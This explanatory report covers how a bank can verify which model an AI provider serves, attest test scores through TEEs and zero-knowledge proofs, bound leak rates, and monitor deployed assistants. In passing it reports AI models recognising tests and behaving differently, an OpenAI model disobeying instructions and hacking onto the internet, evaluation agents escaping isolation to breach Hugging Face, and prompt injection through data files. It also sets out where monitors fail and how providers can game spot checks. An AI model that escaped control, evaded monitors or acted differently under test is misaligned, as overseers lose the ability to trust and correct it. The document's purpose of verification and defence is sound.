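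Other methods compare values from inside the model. With TOPLOC, the provider sends a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, and the checker recomputes them. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, detects 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and sends 25 to 75% less data than existing methods.

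But matching internal values prove only that the promised model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, run the promised model over it once, and send a matching fingerprint. Token-DiFR detects this substitution because it checks whether the tokens are the ones the promised model would choose with that seed.

Recomputation adds almost nothing to the provider's costs. For open models, anyone with the hardware can start today by sending queries that use greedy decoding, which needs no seed. If the weights are secret, the provider has to give an auditor access to them. The auditor also has to see the conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of confidentiality.

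### How many answers to check

The bank doesn't have to recheck everything. Suppose a share f of all answers comes from a substitute, and the bank picks n answers at random. Each pick misses the substitute with probability 1 − f, so the probability of catching at least one substituted answer is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The number of checks needed depends on how rare the substitution is and hardly at all on the amount of traffic, so 300 checks work about as well for a million conversations as for ten thousand. If the share is 0.1%, 300 checks catch the substitution only 26% of the time, and the bank needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

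The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a substitute. If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection with f = 1% and n = 300 falls to about 78%. Short answers make substitutes harder to recognise because each token provides little evidence. If each check also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging an honest answer, 300 checks of an honest provider have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The bank should therefore repeat a failed check, or look for several failures, before it accuses anyone.

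The weakest assumption is that the checked answers are a fair sample of all answers. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely tests, for example by matching them against known benchmark questions, and sends only those to the genuine model. None of the checked answers then come from a substitute model, so the bank has no chance of detecting the substitution, however many checks it pays for.

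The bank can prevent this by saving its real conversations, with the provider's signature on each answer and seed, and choosing which ones to check after the answers have arrived. The provider can't give those conversations special treatment because, when it answers, it doesn't yet know which ones the bank will check.

### Tests that need only the answers

Customers often have neither the weights nor any cooperation from the provider. They can still collect answers from the service and compare them with answers from a source they trust. Gao and colleagues treat this as a standard statistical problem, which is whether two samples come from the same distribution. They measure the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. With x and x′ standing for answers from the trusted source, and y and y′ for answers from the service, they estimate

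E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average. If both sources use the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the two samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To find out whether a result is too large to be luck, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and see how often the shuffled samples differ as much.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a quantised or watermarked model about three times in four. It detected every swap to a different model, except between close relatives such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, where it detected about 75% of swaps.

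Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven deviated from the weights Meta had published for its Llama models. Perplexity failed every test, and one of its models was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai.

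These results show that deviations were common, but not why they occurred. A provider can also deviate because it handles a decoding setting incorrectly or adds a watermark. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a provider uses the original weights. Together.ai passed even though it was one of only two companies that disclosed a change to their models (quantisation). The figures are two years old, and providers may have changed a lot since then.

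Cai and colleagues were less successful with the same kind of test. On smaller models it detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time. On larger models it did better, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, it flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. Other methods that use only text did no better against quantisation. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model from the original scored around 50%, the same as guessing, and asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family but not its version. Token probabilities are stronger evidence, but many providers don't disclose them.

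*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test for resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models. The test asks the reseller's service and the official one to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, and repeats each question many times. Models favour different options when they choose "at random", so the frequencies of their answers form a fingerprint. An audit takes five questions and 250 requests, and it cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the paper's cost analysis. The test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, including closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

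The test has a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, so a bank that ran it every week on an honest reseller should expect two or three false alarms a year. A changed system prompt or decoding setting can also trigger an alarm, even if the model is the right one. Such an alarm may be useful to a customer who was promised the whole deployed system, but it doesn't prove that the reseller substituted another model. A reseller could also easily spot a customer who asks for a random colour 50 times.

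The bigger problem for the bank is finding a trusted source for comparison. Miao and colleagues' test relies on the official service being honest, but the bank buys directly from the provider, so that service is the one it wants to check. Without the weights or another trusted host, the bank can compare the service's answers only with earlier ones, which would reveal a later change but not a substitution in place from the first day.

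### A compressed copy at busy hours

Suppose the bank's provider keeps its weights secret and sends 2% of requests, all at busy times, to a quantised copy. The provider sends anything that looks like a test to the full model. The bank's own tests will almost certainly miss this, because so few requests go to the copy and the provider can recognise repeated questions.

Receipts reveal the quantised copy if it is a separate file with a different hash. They may not reveal it if the approved software quantises the weights while loading them, unless the bank's reviewers noticed that option and the measurements cover the setting.

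Recomputation has the best chance of detecting the copy. If the bank draws 300 stored answers at the end of the month, about six of them should come from the copy, and the chance of drawing at least one is 99.8%. An auditor with the weights could identify them if they are long enough. To limit who sees customers' conversations, the auditor could run the comparison inside a TEE that releases only the scores. The provider would have to agree to all this in the contract, because the auditor can't recompute the answers without the provider's signed seeds and access to its weights.

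## From proving the model to proving its behaviour

If all the checks so far succeed, the bank knows that the promised weights produced an answer, but not whether the next answer will reveal another customer's overdraft. A digest identifies a model but doesn't show how it will behave. A very slight change to one weight produces a completely different digest but hardly changes the model's behaviour, and the digest of a model with a dangerous flaw looks like any other.

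A provider can try to attest to more than the model's identity. It could attest that the model got a stated score on a stated test, that the provider trained the model in a stated way, or that every request passed through a safeguard such as a filter or a permission check. These claims are easy to confuse, but each has a different limit. A score describes only some of the model's answers on one occasion. A training record describes how the model was trained, which determines its behaviour, but nobody can work out that behaviour from the record. A safeguard can check every request and still fail to catch a harmful one.

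### Property attestation

Attesting to a system's properties, and not just its identity, is an older idea from computer security. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das et al., 2023) applied it to models. A prover, such as the company that trained a model, shows a verifier that the model has some property without revealing the confidential data behind it. The method must also rarely give a wrong result, resist cheating by the prover, and be efficient.

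Their main example is the share of women in the census records used to train a model. In the one of their two methods that needs less computation, the verifier trains many small models on similar data of its own, some with the required share of women and some without it. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their first layer of weights, and runs the classifier on the prover's model.

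This worked perfectly when the required share was 0% or 100%. But when the required share was about half, and the verifier allowed 5% of false claims through, it accepted only 13% of the true ones. A cheating prover could also alter the model's first layer to fool the classifier. The attack succeeded every time on models of citation data until the verifier trained the classifier to account for it.

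The other method is cryptographic. The prover splits its data into two random-looking shares and sends them to two servers that must not collude. Together the servers check the property and retrain the model, without either seeing the data. The verdicts are always right, but for one small classifier the process took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic. Duddu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the less demanding method and keeping the cryptographic one for appeals or spot checks.

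The bank needs evidence about the model's answers, because both checks test a property of the training data, and a provider could pass either one with a model that leaks customers' data every day.

### Running the test inside a TEE

In *LAMINATOR*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) replaced both methods with a TEE. Short programs called measurers run inside it. To attest a test score, a measurer hashes the model and the test set, runs the test, and has the hardware sign both hashes together with the score. Other measurers attest how a model was trained or which answer it gave to an input. Each statement contains the model's hash, so a verifier can link the statements to show that a particular answer came from a model that got a particular score on a particular test.

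Hashing and signing increased the tests' running time by at most 0.35%. But the largest model had only 14.7 million weights, and the tests used Intel's SGX, a TEE that runs without a GPU. Training a text classifier with two million weights took 59 hours, nearly all of it spent on ordinary computation.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, moved the idea to Intel TDX with an H100 GPU and to language models with up to 8 billion weights. Large datasets created a new problem. They don't fit in protected memory, and training software reads them from disk in random order, so the operator could change a record between the hashing and the reading. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as the software reads it and multiplies the results:

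MSH = h(d₁‖1) · h(d₂‖2) · … · h(dₙ‖n)

Here dᵢ is a record, i is its position in the dataset, and h is a hash function whose outputs the software multiplies modulo a large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the records can be read in random order. The position numbers make it possible to detect whether an operator has swapped records.

After the TEE runs a test, it signs a report containing the usual challenge and measurements, plus the name of the operation and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. A verifier compares the hashes with reference values from a party it trusts, such as the publisher of the test.

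Llama-3.1-8B took 8.78 minutes to complete MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 7.80 minutes on the same protected machine without the measurements. That is 12.6% longer, or 2.6% if the test set fits in memory. Attesting a single short exchange increased the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the software hashed the whole model first. The paper gives lower percentages because it divides by the longer time. The added time seems acceptable for a test that a provider runs once per version. The whole approach relies on the TEE, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude the physical attacks that have broken TEEs.

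### A private test and private weights

An outside audit usually involves two secrets, the auditor's questions and the provider's model weights. If the provider sees the questions, it can prepare the model for them, and it risks losing its most valuable asset if it gives the auditor the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts both the questions and the weights inside a TEE so that neither side has to reveal its secret to the other.

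The auditor first agrees on the test code and questions with the regulator. The auditor uploads the test and the provider uploads the weights, both encrypted so that only the attested TEE can read them. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in either upload from interfering with the rest, and releases a single overall result. It signs this result together with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the signed result in a transparency log.

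When the provider later loads the model for customers, another TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the audited model and the audit result.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares a GPU with an ordinary processor outside any enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and the PAL*M results suggest it could be much lower.

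The design lets a provider audit a quantised (compressed) copy of a model and deploy the full version. The attestation proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. The quantised model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the full one 58.9%, though part of the gap came from other settings. On a test for toxic answers they were much closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The bank should ask for an audit of the exact file that will serve its customers.

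### Scores without trusted hardware

A supervisor who distrusts the chip makers could ask for a zero-knowledge proof of the score. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a tool that turns many kinds of model into equations for this purpose. The provider runs the test normally, then proves for each question that weights with a given hash produced the answer. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score.

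Publishing every answer has drawbacks for the provider. A competitor could train a copycat model on the answers, and readers could search them for biases that the test wasn't meant to measure, though the public might welcome that scrutiny. With an additional proof, the provider can publish only the score, but this takes more computation and someone has to audit the scoring code.

South and colleagues also describe how a provider can show that its later answers come from the model that earned the score. The provider answers customers immediately and proves an answer afterwards, perhaps only when a customer challenges it. If the provider can't produce a proof with the tested model's hash, it fails the challenge. Their largest examples were small language models, and each token needed its own proof.

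Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report times for larger models. Although the name stands for "proof of training", the method proves how well the finished model does on a measure that the auditor defines, not how it was trained. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving took 131 seconds and checking took less than half a second. These times cover only some of the model's operations, so a full proof would take longer. Even at 131 seconds per test question, 3,000 questions would take about four and a half days on one machine. This is too slow for live chat but acceptable for an audit before release, so proving test scores may be the first practical use of these proofs on large models.

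### Safeguards and permissions

A safeguard such as a filter can cover every conversation, not just the sample covered by a test. To attest that the filter examined an answer, the provider can write the measured software so that it signs answers only after the filter has examined them. The signed record should include hashes of the filter and its thresholds, and the bank's software should reject unsigned answers. Reviewers then have to confirm that the code has no way to sign an answer the filter hasn't examined.

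This proves that the filter ran, but not that it works. A filter that misses half of all leaks would still get a valid signature on every answer. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for attestation in general. They give the example of differential privacy, a training technique that limits what a model retains about any one person. Attestation can confirm that the software used it, but not that the programmers implemented it correctly.

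Permission checks are more useful for agents, because software can compare an action with a rule more easily than it can judge a sentence. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose AEGIS, a system for agents on shared supercomputers. They worry about an agent that obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in a data file it reads. The agent has a valid login and permission to open its user's files, so ordinary security checks find nothing wrong.

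With AEGIS, each agent starts with a signed profile that sets which files it may read, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much data it may send and whether it may share data with other agents. A probe in the operating system records what the agent does. Every second, the system signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system slows the agent down, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends the job and revokes its credentials. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, because one agent could leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

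Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack, three times each. AEGIS detected all twelve attacks, typically after half a second, and raised no alarms during a separate set of 42 harmless actions. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time, but opening and reading files was 24 to 28% slower in a worst-case test. In simulations without the optional list of known attack patterns, AEGIS caught three of the four kinds of attack.

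In that half second, the agents had already sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, enough for a customer's name, account number and balance. AEGIS limits the damage after a violation, but the bank promises that no violation will happen, so it still needs the gateway in front of its account database.

The design also assumes an honest operator, since it trusts the operating system's kernel, the job scheduler and the verifier. It would suit a bank that supervises agents on its own machines. To check a provider, which would control all three components, the bank would need the probe and the verifier to run inside TEEs with a profile that the bank had approved. That profile also has to be thorough, because an action it doesn't forbid doesn't count as a violation.

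### What a clean test allows the bank to conclude

Suppose the provider shows the bank an attested test with 3,000 attempts to extract another customer's data and no leaks. If the assistant leaks with probability p in each conversation, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

An assistant with a leak rate above 0.1% would pass less than one time in twenty, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. For n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is roughly 3/n.

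This bound is weaker than it sounds, because a service that handles ten million requests a day could leak 10,000 times a day and still be within it. The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. To bring the bound down to ten a day, the provider would need three million trials without a leak.

At 500 tokens each, three million trials would cost about $1,800 at the price Schnabl and colleagues paid for an ordinary GPU, or $87,000 in their enclave. Writing that many different tests and grading the answers would be harder than paying for the computing power. If the grader overlooks half of the leaks, the bound doubles. Language models can grade on that scale, but *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) reports that in a pilot study their scores on certain tasks changed when the grading was no longer blind. The paper proposes blind grading with results that the parties commit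 to first and reveal later.

The bank also needs to know how many times the provider ran the test. An assistant that leaks in 0.1% of conversations has a 5% chance of a clean run, but if the provider repeats the test 20 times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one clean run is 64%. Attestation would still show that the clean run was genuine. The auditor should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and log every run.

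The formula is also useful for judging security products. AEGIS made twelve detections out of twelve and raised no alarms on 42 harmless actions. Even if all its trials were independent, these results are compatible with a miss rate of up to 22% and a false alarm rate of up to 7%.

### From the test to real use

So far the 0.1% applies only to the test. To apply it to the bank's customers, the bank has to accept four premises:

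1. The model in use is the one that took the test.
2. The system around the model is the same.
3. The test inputs are representative of real use.
4. The model doesn't behave differently when someone tests it.

Attestation is good evidence that the model in use is the one that was audited, provided that the hash in the audit matches the hash of the model that produced each answer. After an upgrade the hashes no longer match, so the bank needs a new test or a comparison between the versions.

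It gives less support for the claim that the surrounding system is the same. PAL*M's record of a test contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the test set and the score. Its definition doesn't list a system prompt, a filter or a database separately. A provider could truthfully attest that its model leaked nothing in 3,000 trials even if the model had no access to customer records during them. The bank should insist on a test of the whole deployed system, with invented customers in the database and a single hash covering every component.

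A signature cannot show that the test inputs resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real conversations concern joint accounts, the assistant leaks in a tenth of those, and the test includes no such conversations. The true leak rate is then 0.2%, twice the bound, but the provider could repeat the test forever without finding a leak. Drawing the questions at random from past conversations would help, but the provider may have promised not to keep any. Even from a random sample, the bank would learn little about attackers, who keep looking for inputs that work and then use them repeatedly. Only observing real use would reveal those inputs.

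The last premise is the hardest to check. An attestable audit can hide the questions from the provider, but the model still has to read them. The open models in EvalDetectBench scored about 0.8 at telling tests from real use, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, they would rate the test as the more test-like of the two about four times in five. However, EvalDetectBench asked them to make this judgement, and a model in the middle of a task may not consider whether it is being tested.

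A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share d of the tests and never leaks when it does, but leaks at its normal rate otherwise. If it never mistakes a real customer for a test, the bound on its leak rate in use is

0.1% / (1 − d)

The bound rises to 1% if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and to 10% if it recognises 99%, at which point the clean result is almost useless.

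This is a worst case, and the measured effects are smaller. If suspicion caused the whole gap between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's failure rates of 24% and 39% in *SayDo*, a test the model always recognised would understate its failure rate by a factor of about 1.6. The true factor may be closer to 1. But the bank doesn't know the factor for its own model, and the next version may be better at recognising tests. The best precaution is to make the tests hard to recognise, with realistic conversations and a database that looks like the real one.

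### A leak that every check allows

Because a test can easily miss rare leaks, the bank should rely on the gateway wherever a rule about access is enough. The gateway's protection doesn't depend on whether the test inputs are representative or whether the model detects that it is being tested. If the gateway works, the model can't obtain another customer's records from the database, however it behaves.

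The gateway and filter can still miss some disclosures. Suppose a customer asks the assistant about a payment she has received. The sender, who uses the same bank, wrote in the reference line that the money was for his clinic bill. The gateway releases the line because it is part of her own record, and the filter looks for other customers' account numbers and finds none. The assistant then tells her that the sender seems to be having medical treatment.

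Although every attestation is valid, the bank and the provider could still disagree about whether the assistant revealed one customer's data to another. The 3,000 tests don't settle this, because their result depends on how the auditor told the grader to treat such cases. In an attestable audit, those instructions are part of the test code, which the TEE hashes. Before it accepts the score, the bank should check that the instructions define a leak the same way its contract does.

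## What monitoring in use has to see

The leak about the clinic bill began with an ordinary question about a payment. A tester might never think to ask it, so the bank will probably learn of such leaks only by monitoring real conversations. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in use, which would include rerunning the 3,000 leak tests on the live assistant. The bank needs a narrower kind of monitoring that examines how the system handles real requests.

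A tester chooses the questions and usually knows what a good answer looks like. A monitor has to deal with whatever customers type, usually without answers that anyone has marked. But monitoring can find failures that testers didn't foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

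OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often "metagame", or reason about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But the bank can't apply a standard correction to a test score, because a model that recognises a test could behave either better or worse in it than in real use.

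An independent audit can cover the monitoring itself. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluator METR will assess both alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, focusing on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Incident reporting starts only after someone has noticed a problem and decided to report it. OpenAI released six reports of model misbehaviour in September 2026 and warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public. So if the bank's provider reports no incidents, the bank can't conclude that there were none.

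### NIST's six categories

Rao and colleagues' report, NIST AI 800-4, came out in March 2026. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it measures | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
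| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers about mortgage terms |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Customers who trust a wrong answer |
| Security | Where attackers could exploit or misuse the system | Attempts to extract another customer's data |
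| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Answers that break rules on financial advice |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Worse advice for one group of customers |

The categories overlap. A leak of customer data could be a security failure if an attacker caused it, or a functionality failure if the assistant revealed the data on its own, and it may break privacy law in both cases. The bank should therefore make sure someone is responsible for every kind of leak, even if different teams handle security and quality.

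The workshops and the papers both reported a lack of trusted standards for how to monitor, or even what to measure. Correct answers to check outputs against are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are scattered across many machines, and monitoring costs money and needs staff who are hard to hire. Companies also have reasons not to share unflattering findings.

Information is also divided between companies. The provider can see how the model processes a request, while the bank knows who the customer is and which accounts she owns, so neither can easily recognise every leak alone.

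These findings are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how often monitoring fails. Rao and colleagues worked from notes and chat logs, not recordings. Their literature search ended in June 2025, so it doesn't cover the incidents with AI agents in 2026.

### What a monitor can observe

A single request and its answer are the simplest things to examine. A monitor can spot an account number in a reply and check whether that number belongs to the customer. It will have more trouble with a leak like the clinic bill, which involves no account number.

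If the monitor links requests over time, it can also detect someone who extracts data in small pieces. Linked records help the bank check the continuity promise by comparing similar conversations before and after an upgrade.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor reading it may find a plan to look up another customer's account before the model acts. But written reasoning can leave things out, and it may become harder to read in later models. The bank may also be unable to see it. OpenAI, for example, normally shows users only a summary of the reasoning, so only OpenAI can monitor the full text.

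Tool actions are the best evidence for the promise about customer data because the gateway logs every record the assistant obtains. The bank still has to check the replies to see what the assistant revealed.

People affected by a failure can report it, as a customer of Sage reportedly did after receiving other customers' data. But the person whose data leaks usually isn't in the conversation and may never find out. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. OpenAI has described a method that doesn't depend on formal complaints, in which reasoning models read past conversations and look for signs in the user's reactions that something went wrong. A reply such as "How do you know he's ill?" might be one such sign. The method also covers cases where the user didn't realise that something had gone wrong.

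All of these observations can help the bank check the promise about customer data, but they are much less useful for checking the promised snapshot. A sudden change in speed or style is only a reason to check receipts or recompute answers.

None of them shows whether one of the provider's employees read a prompt. Monitoring can even cause the provider to break its promise that employees won't read prompts, if an alarm leads to a person reading the conversation.

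### Misuse and misbehaviour

Monitoring has to detect both people misusing a system that works as designed and a system misbehaving despite its users' good intentions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives an example of each. An employee with privileged access could remove a model's safety filters and use the model for a cyberattack. An unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly.

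Misuse usually leaves traces in the requests and the accounts that send them, but a model's own misbehaviour may not. A monitor that examined only the instructions to OpenAI's model would have found a request to keep the results private. The evidence of misbehaviour was in the model's actions, and perhaps in its reasoning, so a monitor for misbehaviour needs access to both.

The right response also depends on whether the user or the assistant is misbehaving. If a fraudster tries to trick the assistant into revealing a balance, the bank can suspend the fraudster's account. But if the assistant volunteers the balance, the bank has to fix or withdraw the assistant, because suspending the customer who received it wouldn't help.

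An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an innocent customer uploads, and the assistant may obey them. The customer's request looks harmless, so the monitor also has to examine the document and the assistant's actions. Investigators need all three to avoid blaming the customer.

### Ten harmful sessions among ten million

Suppose a provider handles ten million sessions a month, ten of which are harmful. Its monitor detects 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

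true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is true, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly. Better detection would hardly help, because catching every harmful session would add only 0.1 true alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

The same problem makes the number of alarms a poor measure of whether an upgrade has made harmful sessions more common. If harmful sessions double from ten to twenty, total alarms rise from about 10,010 to about 10,020. Chance alone often moves a total of that size by 100.

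A second review makes the alarms manageable. Suppose a more capable model examines every flagged session and passes on 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about nine true alarms and 100 false ones. At 15 minutes each, people could check them in about 27 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the original alarms.

The second review works best if it uses new evidence. If it examines the same text as the first monitor, the same innocent phrases may mislead it, and it will pass on more than 1% of the false alarms. A reviewer with access to the gateway's log could dismiss many of them immediately.

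A second review can catch what the first monitor missed only if it also receives some unflagged sessions. In OpenAI's system, the second review gets a random 5% of these. If the first monitor missed all ten harmful sessions, a 5% sample would include at least one about 40% of the time. But 5% of ten million is 500,000 sessions, about 50 times as many as the first monitor flags, so random checks could easily become the main expense.

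Ten real cases a month are too few to measure whether the monitor detects 99% of harmful sessions, and the provider may not know about the cases the monitor missed. The provider therefore has to test the monitor on known cases too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current traffic. The results show how well the monitors detect failures like the ones in the tests, but they are weaker evidence of how well the monitors detect new kinds.

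### OpenAI's monitoring from training to release

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company combines monitoring with alignment, isolation and safeguards that block harmful requests. The emphasis on each changes as a model moves from research to internal use to release.

During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation; for example, it now keeps the training environments of its most advanced models off the live internet. Isolation offers less protection later, when employees can give a model access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the account, says OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level protection and real-time monitoring. OpenAI looks for models that evade security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. After release, it has to watch for misuse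 by customers as well as misbehaviour by the model, at a much larger scale.

In October, OpenAI had described in more detail how it monitors its own research and internal use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the first stages. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal calculations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. For the most advanced training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer.

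Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* describes a further automated stage for sensitive work, which compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. The comparison can reveal an action that the agent left out of its own account.

OpenAI uses the system internally to monitor models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra in every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where they can use tools. It also monitors most work with somewhat less capable models and all internal Codex traffic. Outside the company, an adjusted version of the system covers only some use, so the bank can't assume that anyone monitors its assistant in this way.

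Even an accurate monitor can't detect misbehaviour in activity it doesn't cover. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't running its misbehaviour monitors on those evaluations. In August, it said it had focused its monitoring on internal use and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the highest risk.

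OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitors after the incident and ran the replay itself. An incident in September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a flaw in the network settings, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Still, this was only one incident, and it doesn't show how many others the monitors missed.

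An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of being told to. It checks each request for model output centrally, so stopping a job doesn't depend on the job's own code. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. It covers OpenAI's research systems, and customer-facing systems have other ways to take down a model.

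These times would be short enough to stop an attack that takes hours, but not to stop the bank's assistant from revealing a balance in a single reply. A similar system could still prevent a second leak.

### Twenty requests that look harmless

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single request. Suppose the odds that a customer is misusing the assistant are one in a million, and she sends a request that misusers are twice as likely to send as innocent customers are. The odds double to two in a million, still far too low to justify an alarm.

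If she sends twenty such requests and each is independent evidence, the odds double twenty times:

1/1,000,000 × 2^20 ≈ 1.05

That is a probability of about 51%. A monitor that scored every request separately would give each one odds of two in a million and raise no alarm. One that linked the requests and had an alarm threshold of one in a thousand would raise the alarm at the tenth request.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a real threat in which no single answer has to look dangerous. In distillation, someone trains one model on another's answers. A model trained on many harmless answers about programming and defensive security may learn skills that are also useful for attacks, without acquiring the original model's safeguards. OpenAI therefore combines its automated classifiers with investigations of coordinated attempts.

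The calculation assumes that requests are independent, meaning that each is twice as likely to come from a misuser whatever else the customer has asked. Real requests rarely meet this condition. A customer who asks what makes a large transfer trigger a fraud check will probably ask follow-up questions, whether she is committing fraud or buying a house. If the first request doubles the odds of misuse and each of the other nineteen raises them by only 10%, the odds reach about twelve in a million, or one in 82,000. If she sends the same question twenty times because the app keeps failing, the odds may not rise beyond the first doubling.

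The monitor also has to count evidence of innocence, because a monitor that adds up only suspicious requests will end up accusing the assistant's most frequent users. Someone who has used the assistant for years may well have sent twenty slightly suspicious requests among thousands of ordinary ones. If each ordinary request lowers the odds of misuse by 1%, about 70 of them cancel one doubling of those odds.

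Linking also requires knowing which requests come from the same person. A fraudster can send twenty requests from twenty accounts, one from each. Conversely, thousands of the bank's customers may reach the provider through the bank's single account. If the provider links all their requests, it may mistake innocent questions from different people for the activity of one suspicious customer.

The bank could attach a fixed code to each customer's requests, so the provider can link them without knowing her name. But Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can help others identify the person behind such a code. And if the provider keeps no prompts under zero data retention, it can't read the earlier ones when the twentieth arrives. The bank would then have to link the requests itself, using its own records.

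## What privacy law and contracts keep from view

The bank or the provider can link a customer's requests over several weeks only if it stores them. Whether it may store them depends on the law and on what it has promised. "Privacy" can refer to several promises, and a form of monitoring may break one of them without breaking the others.

### Four protections with one name

A provider that promises privacy may mean that no employee reads the conversations, that none of its software examines them, that outsiders can't obtain them, or that it won't use them for another purpose. The model has to process every prompt, so a promise about software can only cover other programs.

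| Promise | Monitoring it rules out | Monitoring it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No employee reads the conversations | People checking alarms against the text | Classifiers and AI reviewers that pass on only a verdict |
| No software except the model examines them | Filters, classifiers and linking by content | Counting requests, and checks on the bank's own machines |
| Outsiders can't obtain them | Sending transcripts to an auditor or researcher | The provider's own monitoring, even by its staff |
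| The provider won't use them for another purpose | Reusing safety logs to train a model, for example | Any monitoring the provider named as a purpose at the start |

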